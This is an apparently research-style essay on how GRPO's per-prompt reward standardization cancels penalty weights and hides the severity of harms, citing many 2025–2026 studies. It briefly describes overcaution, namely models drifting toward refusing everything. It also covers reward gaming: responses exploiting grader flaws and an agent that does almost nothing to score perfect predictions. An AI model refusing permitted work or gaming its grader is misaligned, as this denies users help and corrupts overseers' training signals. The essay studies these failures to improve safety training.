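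### Groups of two

In a group of two, a catastrophic response gets an advantage of −1, the same as a response only slightly worse than the other. Vojnovic and Yun show that when rewards are random, training with groups of this size depends only on how often one response gets a higher reward than another.

In the backup example, half of all pairs contain one bold and one safe response, and the bold one wins 99% of those comparisons. The average update is

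$$\frac12 \times \frac12 \times (0.99 - 0.01) = 0.245$$

If bold responses lose the data with probability $q$, the update toward bold responses is $(1-2q)/4$. This is positive whenever $q$ is below one half, so even a 49% chance of losing the data would not reverse it, however large the loss.

Vojnovic and Yun point out that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on comparisons between pairs of responses, has the same preference model. The model is sensible there because raters say only which response is better, not by how much. In GRPO, a penalty of −1,000 does specify how bad a response is, but dividing by the group's standard deviation discards that information.

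Counting wins can also fail to produce any ranking. Suppose response A gets a reward of 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B gets 1, 6 or 8, and C gets 3, 5 or 7. All three have an average reward of 5, but A beats B in five of nine comparisons, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. These preferences form a cycle, so they can't be reproduced by giving each response a single utility.

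### When the whole group shares the same luck

Larger groups help in the backup example because each response risks disaster independently. When one random event determines the whole group's rewards, even an infinite group doesn't correct the sign.

Forecasting is such a case. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model can forecast either 90% or 99.9%. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, a standard rule under which the honest forecast has the highest expected reward. If the event happens, the overconfident forecast scores 0.104 more than the honest one. If it doesn't, it scores 4.605 less. The average difference is

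$$0.9 \times 0.104 - 0.1 \times 4.605 \approx -0.37$$

so honesty is better. Now let the group contain equal numbers of both forecasts, all scored against the same outcome. After standardization, the overconfident forecasts get +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$, whatever the size of the group. Centring keeps the two sizes and favours honesty.

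*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found this pattern in experiments with uncertain outcomes. GRPO produced overconfident predictions with the division and calibrated ones without it. The paper attributes the difference to the expected advantages, which are approximately unbiased without the division. The division makes them too high for overconfident predictions, and this bias becomes more extreme once the policy is already very overconfident. These experiments are the closest published evidence for the reversal in the backup example, because in both cases the division shrinks a rare large loss until frequent small gains outweigh it.

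### Protection from grader errors

The limit on advantages is useful because graders make mistakes. If a bug gives a good answer a reward of −1,000 in the group from the first table, centring alone gives that answer an advantage of about −875, which could dominate the whole batch. Standardization limits the advantage to −2.65. Similarly, if a response exploits a flaw in the grader and receives a reward of +1,000, standardization limits its advantage to +2.65.

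Some methods further limit the effect of extreme rewards. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), on controlling ride-hailing fleets, passes standardized rewards through a function that keeps them between −1 and 1, partly for this reason. *G3PO* (2026) describes Group Ordinal Policy Optimisation (GOPO), which uses only the order of the rewards. The best response gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. The argument for GOPO is that reward models trained on human comparisons judge which response is better more reliably than they judge how much better it is.

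This argument is much stronger for learned reward models than for a penalty that a developer set in proportion to expected harm. A program can't distinguish a bug that produces −1,000 from a real loss of 1,000 by the rewards alone, so protecting against the bug also removes information about how severe the real loss is.

Standardization doesn't protect very well even against scoring errors, because the faulty score still masks the differences between the correctly scored responses. Li and colleagues prove that a better estimate of the group's centre can't fix this. If every deviation from a stable centre is divided by the same number, then as one reward becomes extreme, either that response's advantage grows without limit or the advantages of all the others shrink to zero.

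Li and colleagues compress each deviation before computing the divisor. They replace a deviation $u$ with $u/\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}$, which stays close to $u$ when the deviation is small and approaches a fixed maximum size, $\kappa$, when it is large. The table compares four rules on the group with four good responses, three mediocre ones and one with a reward of −1,000. For GOPO, tied responses each receive the average of their ranks. For Li and colleagues' rule, $\kappa$ is 1 and the centre is the simplest of the robust averages they define.

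| Rule | Good | Mediocre | Disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centring only | +125.5 | +124.5 | −875.5 |
| Per-prompt standardization | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| GOPO | +1.14 | −0.86 | −2.00 |
| Compressed deviations | +0.94 | −0.65 | −1.80 |

The last two rules restore the contrast between good and mediocre responses, but neither restores severity, since a reward of −10 would give practically the same numbers. They are better than standardization for a developer who worries only about grader errors. In Li and colleagues' test on saved groups, compression kept 52% of the contrast after the largest shift, compared with 3.6% for standardization. When Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with compression as the only change, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by one percentage point.

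The per-prompt divisor also magnifies small errors. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores may be noise, and dividing by that spread can make the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a learned reward model supplied the scores. Removing it made little difference with right-or-wrong maths rewards, which had no such noise.

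*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes an extreme case where the reward for a recommendation is the share of 40 people who chose the item. If only one response in a group names an item that anyone chose, its advantage is the same whether one person or all 40 chose it. One training run with this reward and a per-prompt divisor diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, which used a different model and controlled the length of its lists, trained normally, so the paper treats this amplification as a worst case.

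## What happens when a harm penalty is added to other rewards?

Developers who want a model to be both useful and safe often combine several scores into a *composite reward*, such as a point for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for length and a large penalty for harm. The weights are meant to reflect how much each part matters. If the training program adds the parts together and then divides by the group's standard deviation, the weights no longer reliably control how much each part affects training. A minor part can affect training as strongly as a major one, and a hundredfold increase in the harm penalty can have almost no effect.

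### How a small coefficient cancels

Suppose a working program earns a reward of 1 and clear comments earn an extra 0.1. In a group of four programs, all four fail and two have clear comments, so the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two programs had worked and two had failed.

In another group, two programs work and two fail, and one of each has clear comments. The rewards are 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Clear comments raise a program's advantage by only 0.2 here, compared with 2 in the group of failures. With centring alone, they would raise it by 0.1 in both groups.

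To see why, let $s_i$ be the minor score of response $i$ and $\lambda$ its coefficient. If every response fails the main task, they all get the same task reward $C$, so $r_i = C + \lambda s_i$. The mean is $C + \lambda \bar s$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda \sigma_s$, which gives

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda (s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda \sigma_s + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

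The coefficient cancels, so lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 doesn't weaken the minor term in these groups, as long as $\lambda\sigma_s$ is still much larger than $\varepsilon$.

If the task reward were the only reward, the responses in a group of failures would all get the same reward, and the group would have no effect on training. The minor term gives such groups full-size advantages. These groups can be very common early in training or on hard problems, and they made up more than half of the groups that Nie and colleagues recorded.

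### Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000

A model might give eight responses to a request that it can answer safely or dangerously. Two are helpful and safe, four are refusals, and two are helpful but dangerous. A helpful response gets a reward of 1, minus a penalty if it is dangerous. The table shows the standardized advantages.

| Penalty | Helpful and safe | Refusal | Dangerous | Gap between safe answer and refusal |
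| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 10 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.002 |

Raising the penalty to 1 makes a dangerous answer as bad as a refusal, and raising it to 10 makes the answer clearly worse, as a developer would expect. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 changes the dangerous answers' advantage by less than 0.01. It mainly removes the difference in advantage between a safe, helpful answer and a refusal.

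*TAP* proves more generally that if $k$ of the $G$ responses break a rule and all receive the same penalty, their advantage approaches $-\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ as the penalty grows. The squared advantages in any group whose rewards vary always add up to $G$, so a larger penalty can't give the group more influence over training. The proof also implies that if checking before acting slightly lowers the reward, an attempt that checks stays just below an unchecked attempt that happened to succeed, however large the penalty for a violation.

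The size of the penalty has no effect in groups where harm doesn't vary. Either no response is dangerous and the penalty never applies, or all eight are dangerous and centring removes the penalty they share. In the second case, a formatting bonus of 0.1 would determine the advantages by itself, and training would reinforce the best-formatted dangerous answers as strongly as if the bonus were larger.

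Cancellation can also make a penalty much stronger than intended. If eight responses are equally unhelpful and only one of them is dangerous, that one reaches the −2.65 limit even with a penalty of 0.01. The penalty's influence therefore depends on what else varies in the group, which the developer doesn't control.

*GDEPO* (2026) shows that the other parts of a composite reward can give a correct response a negative advantage. This is a flaw when those parts are minor bonuses, but a harm penalty is meant to have this effect, because a correct answer that endangers someone should become less likely.

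### A prediction reward that ruined the task

Wang tested coefficient cancellation on the household tasks described earlier. Completing a task earned 10 and failing earned 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The agent received $\lambda$ times the change in this score since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards add up to at most $\lambda$. With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is at most 1% of the reward for success.

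Wang proves that $\lambda$ cancels in groups where every attempt fails, provided that the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If that penalty accounts for most of the variation, $\lambda$ has no influence either. In these groups, $\lambda$ matters only when the prediction reward and the penalty contribute similar amounts of variation.

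To check this, Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Advantages in all-fail groups reached magnitudes of about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend over the tenfold range. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for a run without the prediction reward. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters also collapsed, as did runs with group sizes of 8 and 16.

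The study's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to avoid surprise doesn't retreat to a dark room and stay there. Wang's agents retreated in a similar way. In a replay of the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, the agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and it usually repeated its previous action. Its predictions became perfect because almost nothing changed. It also took fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, so it looked better by that measure even though it completed no tasks. As successes became rarer, there were more all-fail groups, which strengthened the pressure towards predictability.

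Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. Success was then 51.6%, about the same as the 49.5% baseline. On a larger test of 140 games, success was 52.9%, compared with 42.9% for the baseline. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 57.9% on the same test, so these results don't show that the prediction reward helped.

Using a single divisor for the whole batch also prevented the collapse, though success was 48.4% with the prediction reward, compared with 55.2% without it. Discarding all-fail groups while keeping the per-prompt divisor gave 39.6% success. When Wang removed the division only after a run had collapsed, success stayed at zero for another 50 training steps.

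The full study covers 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished, and Wang registered predictions in advance. Most configurations had only one run, and the comparisons used one family of models and about a quarter of the usual amount of training. The cancellation follows from algebra and doesn't depend on these choices, but the speed and severity of the collapse might.

### A length penalty and the wrong filter

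Discarding unanimous groups, as *DAPO* does, should protect against this kind of collapse, but that depends on which score the filter compares. The training library verl lets users filter on correctness or on another score, such as the composite reward. Eight wrong answers of different lengths have the same correctness score, but a length penalty gives them different composite rewards, so a filter on the composite reward keeps them.

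Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, measured the difference using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. The shortest wrong answers therefore scored highest among the wrong answers. Yu based the test on a real incident in which a search agent's answers shrank from about 24 characters to 7.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 40 steps on GSM8K, with five responses per prompt. Its accuracy was about 71.5% at the start, and the next table shows its accuracy at the end. The figures with the division are averages over four runs, three of which used the same random seed. The figures without it come from one run each.

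| Filter | Per-prompt standardization | Centring only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| On the composite reward | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| On correctness | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the collapsed runs, final responses were about 3 to 18 tokens long. Without a filter, accuracy ranged from 0% to 24.7% across the four runs, and even the best run lost most of its original accuracy. Lowering the maximum length penalty to 0.1 didn't help, since accuracy without a filter was 5.5%. Raising it to 0.5 gave 0%.

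Yu illustrates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation with a group in which every answer fails and rewards range from about −0.30 to −0.05. The standard deviation is about 0.09, so standardization turns these small differences into advantages of about ±1.4. Centring alone leaves them at about ±0.12, while advantages in a mixed group are about ±0.7, so the correct answers in mixed groups can outweigh the pressure to be brief.

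The same pattern appeared in single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. With standardization, accuracy fell to 0% both without a filter and with a filter on the composite reward, but reached 64.7% with a filter on correctness. With centring, accuracy finished between 63.9% and 67.5% in all three runs. Yu also ran verl's official DAPO trainer, changing only the filter setting. Accuracy ended at 16.0% with the filter on the composite reward and 76.3% with the filter on correctness.

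The correctness filter would be a poor remedy when the reward includes a harm penalty. While the model was healthy, the filter removed 16 to 24 of the 32 groups in a typical batch. If every answer in one of those groups is correct but one is dangerous, the filter discards the penalty on the dangerous answer along with the group. A developer using a harm penalty would need to keep groups in which harm varies, even if correctness doesn't.

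### Would a harm penalty cause the same collapse?

The two collapses came from a reward for prediction and a penalty for length. Neither study tested severe harms or a penalty for them. Cancellation applies to any minor term, but the damage depends on how the policy can improve that term.

Some amplified terms did no visible damage. Wang's baseline runs all applied an invalid-action penalty, even in all-fail groups, and none collapsed. Yu found no collapse when wrong answers scored better for using the expected format or for being long rather than short, though each setup was tested in a single run. In both cases, the model could improve its score without abandoning the task, whereas a very short response leaves no room for an answer.

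Whether the agent can control the signal also matters. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar variance, success fell to 23.4% but never stayed at zero. Amplified noise was enough to slow learning, but success collapsed completely only when the agent could improve the signal by doing less.

A model can avoid a harm penalty by refusing every request. The table for the dangerous request shows that a very large penalty also nearly removes the disadvantage of refusing in groups where harm varies. It is reasonable to expect this combination to produce overcautious models, but that is an inference from the algebra and from experiments on other rewards.

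The risk from cancellation also depends on how often all-fail groups occur. Yu found at most one among 32 groups when a 7-billion-parameter model attempted GSM8K, where it already answered 91% of questions correctly. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that a model still often fails, which are also where developers are most tempted to add partial rewards.

### Adding first or standardizing first

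The methods considered so far add the parts of the reward and then standardize the total. The alternative is to standardize each part within the group and then add the results. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) works out how the two approaches differ.

Let $R$ be the main reward, $C$ a cost such as a broken safety rule, and $S = R - \lambda C$ the total. Adding first gives

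$$\frac{S_i - \bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\left(\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}\right) - \lambda\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\left(\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}\right)$$

The brackets contain the standardized reward and the standardized cost, so the effective multiplier on the cost is $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$ rather than $\lambda$. If the main reward doesn't vary, then $\sigma_S = \lambda\sigma_C$ and the effective multiplier is 1 for every positive $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels, as it did at the start of this section.

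In the group with two dangerous answers, with a penalty of 10, the effective multiplier is 1.07 for danger and 0.12 for helpfulness. Raising the penalty to 1,000 changes these to 1.00 and 0.001. The developer meant to put more weight on danger, but that weight hardly changed and the weight on helpfulness almost disappeared.

Standardizing first uses $\lambda$ as written:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda\,\frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

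The same eight responses then get these advantages:

| Weight on danger | Helpful and safe | Refusal | Dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.58 | −0.42 | −0.73 |
| 10 | +6.77 | +4.77 | −16.3 |
| 1,000 | +578 | +576 | −1,731 |

The dangerous answers' advantage now grows with the weight, and the gap between a safe answer and a refusal stays at 2.

Standardizing the two parts of the reward before adding them doesn't recover the original objective, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. With equal weights, the original reward gives a dangerous answer and a refusal the same score of 0. Standardizing first gives the dangerous answer a lower score because danger is rarer than unhelpfulness in this group. The relative weight of the two parts therefore depends on how often danger and unhelpfulness occur.

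*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for standardizing each reward before adding them. Suppose there are two right-or-wrong rewards and a group of two responses, and one response beats the other on either one reward or both. Adding the rewards before standardizing gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both cases. Standardizing each reward before adding gives ±1 when one reward differs and ±2 when both do. (GDPO uses the sample standard deviation, which makes each figure about 30% smaller.) GDPO then divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which preserves the two-to-one ratio between the cases.

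The ratio of 2 is the number of rewards that favour the better response. It doesn't reflect how much either reward matters unless the developer sets the weights to do so.

### Which order works better?

In Girgis and colleagues' method, the developer sets a limit on how often the policy may break each rule. Training raises the rule's multiplier when violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. The method works only if raising a multiplier strengthens the rule, so it is a good test of the two orders.

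In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. When the rewards were combined with fixed weights and the sum was standardized, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost completely, and larger weights made little difference. A likely reason is that standardization cancels the weight in any group where all attempts reach the goal or all fail, so the lava penalty acts at full strength there. Standardizing each reward before summing made it possible to control lava visits gradually, and the agent reached the goal more often.

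The opposite problem occurred in a driving experiment that required a 3-billion-parameter model to stay within the drivable area in at least 99% of scenes. When the rule's penalty was added to the other rewards before standardizing, its multiplier rose almost to its maximum, but compliance on real scenes reached only 88.7%. Standardizing before adding raised compliance to 92.8%. Adding first can therefore make a rule much stronger or much weaker than its multiplier suggests.

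The next table shows overall driving scores, from 0 to 1, and accuracy on GSM8K. The maths experiment rewarded short answers and treated correctness as one of the rules.

| Test | Add first | Standardize first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters | 75.1% | 80.2% |
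| GSM8K, 7 billion parameters | 73.1% | 88.7% |

A version of PPO with the same kind of limits did slightly better on the synthetic scenes (0.536) and on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model (89.1%). PPO has no groups to standardize, so limits on behaviour don't require either order.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also got better results by standardizing the rewards separately before adding them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, GDPO, which standardizes first, had an average accuracy of 32.8% and produced the correct format in 80.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for ordinary GRPO.

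The same experiment is evidence against dropping the division by the standard deviation. When the rewards were added and only centred, accuracy was 29.3% but the format was never correct. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. In groups where the calls were equally good, standardization would have amplified the format differences, which may have helped here because the developers wanted the model to learn the format. Wang's prediction reward, by contrast, was only there to serve another goal.

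Separate standardization worked less well for Wang, who standardized the prediction reward by itself in one set of runs and limited its contribution to about $\lambda$. These runs didn't collapse, but their success rates on the 140-game test were 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines. Separate standardization still enlarges the smallest differences in the prediction reward, so training keeps pushing the agent to improve that reward after the useful differences are gone.

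Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *PAPO* by restricting which answers the minor term applies to. They trained maths models with one score for correctness and another for the quality of the reasoning, and standardized the quality scores only among correct answers. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a highest accuracy of 51.3% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 46.3% using correctness alone and 46.7% when the two scores were multiplied and then standardized once. The same restriction wouldn't work for a harm score, because a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

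### Keeping a harm signal without losing severity

The main benefit of standardizing a harm penalty before adding it to other rewards is that variation in those rewards can't shrink its effect. Suppose helpfulness scores in a group of eight responses have a standard deviation of 50, and one response incurs a harm penalty of 10. Adding the penalty to the helpfulness scores before standardizing lowers that response's advantage by only about 0.18. If a separate 0/1 harm score is standardized first, the response gets −2.65 from that score, however widely helpfulness varies.

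The separate harm score still doesn't preserve severity. Suppose a developer assigns a harm of 1 to a rude remark and 1,000 to a recipe for poison, and each is the only harmful response in its own group of eight. Both receive the same standardized harm score, the limit of −2.65. Replacing the 0/1 score with a severity scale therefore doesn't help when only one response in the group is harmful.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, state the general rule that standardization cancels any positive weight applied to a score beforehand, but not a weight applied afterwards. In their experiments, they trained models on medical questions, with a separate yes-or-no reward for each item on a checklist. Essential items had a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. Because they applied these weights before standardizing, the difference between 0 and 0.3 became the same as the difference between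 0 and 1, and the weights had no effect.

To preserve the difference in severity, the program would have to multiply the standardized harm scores by 1 in the group with the rude remark and by 1,000 in the group with the poison recipe. It could then divide all the scores by the standard deviation of the whole batch without changing that ratio. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation again would erase the difference.

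A single weight for all harms can make harm count for more than helpfulness, but it can't make one harm count for more than another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends standardizing helpfulness and safety separately and giving safety twice the weight because safety failures are worse. That rule would give the poison recipe and the rude remark the same doubled weight. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also normalizes safety and helpfulness separately, though with PPO's learned baselines, and treats safety as the primary objective. The rules in Girgis and colleagues' method have 0/1 costs, so their multipliers respond to how often the policy breaks a rule, not to how much damage it does.

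Montero and colleagues address another weakness of adding standardized scores, which they call *constraint neglect*. A response can make up for a failure on safety with high scores elsewhere. RVPO replaces the average of the standardized scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$ with a soft minimum, which is the number $A$ that satisfies

$$e^{-kA} = \frac{e^{-kZ_1} + e^{-kZ_2} + \dots + e^{-kZ_M}}{M}$$

When $k$ is close to zero, $A$ is nearly the average of the scores. As $k$ grows, $A$ approaches the lowest score. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model reached an average best score of 0.254 with RVPO and 0.207 with GDPO, over five training runs each. But the formula gives the most weight to the lowest standardized score, which isn't necessarily the most serious failure. If only one response in the group omits a greeting and only one recommends a dangerous dose, the two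 failures get the same standardized score.

Weights must be applied after standardization to preserve severity, but changing a weight doesn't guarantee a proportionate change in behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems within a length limit. Under GDPO, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to do it even with a reduced weight.

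They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when a response is harmless. This would stop a harmful response from earning credit for being helpful, but it would treat every response above the harm threshold alike.

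Montero and colleagues tested the checklist weights both before and after standardization. Applying them after standardization instead of before raised GDPO's final HealthBench score from 0.026 to 0.213 but lowered RVPO's from 0.204 to 0.078. Because each setting was run only once, with weights such as 1.0 and 0.3, these results are weak evidence about how training would respond to weights that differ a thousandfold.

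## Are rare severe harms hidden from training?

Per-prompt standardization can hide how severe a harm is, but it doesn't hide that the harm happened. A harm can also fail to influence training because the policy never produces it during the run or because the grader doesn't recognize it. Both problems arise whether or not rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Standardization is responsible only when the policy produces a harmful response, the grader gives it a reward that reflects its severity, and the division removes that information.

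### Harms that training never samples

If a policy responds harmfully to a prompt with probability $q$, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one harmful response with probability $1-(1-q)^G$. At a harm rate of 1%, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one harmful response ($1 - 0.99^8$). A run of $N$ responses contains no harmful response with probability $(1-q)^N$, which is close to $e^{-qN}$ when $q$ is small. The table applies these formulas to a run of a million responses.

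| Harm rate | Groups of eight with a case | Expected cases in the run | Chance of no case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 10,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.00008% | 0.1 | 90% |

These calculations don't involve rewards, so normalizing rewards differently can't change the result. Many runs are also shorter than a million responses. The safety training in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* lasted 4,500 steps with 72 responses each, or 324,000 responses. A one-in-a-million harm would be absent from 72% of runs of that length.

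Deployed models answer far more queries than they do in training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output produces one a day on average if it answers a million queries a day. At the same volume, a one-in-ten-million harm occurs about every ten days, but a training run of a million responses would probably not sample it.

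Estimating such small probabilities by simple counting takes too many samples, so *Estimating Tail Risks* proposes a method that uses fewer samples to find the probability of harmful output on a given prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study how likely each query is to produce a target behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probability they observe grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can forecast risks at up to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

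These methods measure rare harms without reducing them, but they could show a developer which prompts to sample. An overall harm rate of one in ten million might come from one prompt in 100,000, on which the model responds harmfully 1% of the time. If the developer found that prompt and trained on it, 7.7% of the groups of eight responses to it would contain a harmful one.

Training can also change the probability of a harm that it never samples, because all responses share the same parameters. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for such side effects. Let $s$ be 1 for responses with some trait and 0 for all others, and let $\omega$ be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait's rate then changes by the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$. For a harm with rate $q$, this works out as

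$$\Delta q = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) = q\,(\bar\omega_{\text{harm}} - 1)$$

where $\bar\omega_{\text{harm}}$ is the average of $\omega$ over harmful responses. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value in a population.

To test the formula, Soubki and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The formula closely matched the measured change in how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model, even though the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct and did not depend on whether it agreed with the suggestion. A rare harm could likewise become more common if the updates that favour highly rewarded responses also favour harmful ones. Severity can affect the harm's rate only by changing $\omega$. If training never samples the harm,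 no penalty enters an update, so severity has no effect under any rule.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework concerns how often a trait occurs, so it is more relevant to the frequency of harms than to their severity.

### Harms that the grader misses

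If the grader misses a harm, the response gets the same reward as a harmless one, and training may reinforce it. False alarms are also a problem when harms are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of its flags are wrong. Raising the penalty a thousandfold to reflect severity would also raise it for those 999 harmless responses.

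Agreement between graders on average error rates is limited evidence that they catch rare severe harms. *Rethinking GRPO* scored a GRPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters using three kinds of grader. The model's average error, which counts both harmful responses and refusals of harmless requests, was 15.5% according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, 16.5% according to GPT-6 and 16.8% according to human raters. A grader could miss every case of a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 responses without visibly changing its figure.

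A grader can also detect a harm without recording how severe it is. The preliminary experiments in *Rethinking GRPO* used safety rewards with only two values, so a vague hint and a complete set of instructions for the same crime would get the same reward. Removing the per-prompt divisor can't add the missing information about severity.

The paper also proves what happens when every response within reach of the policy is unsafe and has the same reward. All the advantages are zero, so only the parts of the objective that don't depend on the reward still act on that prompt. In this study, those were a KL penalty and an *entropy bonus*, which encourages varied responses. If the two have equal weight, as they did here, the objective is highest when each response's probability is proportional to the square root of its starting probability. Two unsafe responses with starting probabilities of 99%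 and 1% would end up at about 91% and 9%. If the second is much more dangerous, the combination of a yes-or-no grader and an entropy bonus would make the more severe harm about nine times as common.

The experiments showed a similar pattern. During training, unsafe responses to difficult harmful prompts remained frequent and became more varied in meaning. Centring alone would not prevent this.

### Standardization can give rare failures more weight

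When the program samples a rare failure and the grader scores it as a failure, dividing by the standard deviation can help training learn from it. A group with one failure has a smaller standard deviation than an evenly split group with the same two reward values, so the division enlarges its update more.

To find out how much more, suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt fail, and that each failure has a reward $L$ lower than a success. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $L\sigma$, where

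$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

is the standard deviation they would have if a success earned 1 and a failure 0. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the standardized update for a group is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the successes and $\bar s_-$ is its average over the failures. Standardization cancels $L$, so the formula holds for failures of any severity. Centring doesn't divide by $L\sigma$, so its update is

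$$L\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The division therefore multiplies a group's update by $1/(L\sigma)$. For an evenly split group with rewards of 0 and 1, $L$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 1/2, so the update doubles. For a lone failure, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the division multiplies the update by $G/(L\sqrt{G-1})$. The lone failure gains weight relative to the evenly split group if this number is greater than 2, which means

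$$L < \frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

In a group of eight, the break-even severity is $8/(2\sqrt 7) \approx 1.51$. Standardization increases the weight of a lone failure if it is less than about 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary error, and decreases it if the failure is worse. The next table gives the size of the update for a lone failure as a multiple of the update for an evenly split 0/1 group, assuming that the difference between $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ has the same length in both groups.

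| Severity of the lone failure | Centring only | Per-prompt standardization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 438 | 0.66 |

The break-even severity rises with group size, to 2.1 for 16 responses and 4.0 for 64. Even at those sizes, standardization removes nearly all the extra weight of an error 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one.

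For ordinary errors, standardization gives a small gain over centring alone. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, the prompt's average update in groups of eight is 4.0% of the update for an evenly split prompt with centring, and 5.6% with standardization. In very large groups, standardization would raise the share to 20%, because a failure's advantage could reach −9.95, compared with a limit of −2.65 in groups of eight.

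Yang and colleagues also prove that centring under-penalizes wrong answers to easy prompts in groups with mixed results. At a success rate of 99%, the average penalty in a group of eight is about 0.87 instead of 0.99. This adds little to the case for dividing, because almost all of the shortfall comes from the factor $(G-1)/G$, which applies to every prompt equally.

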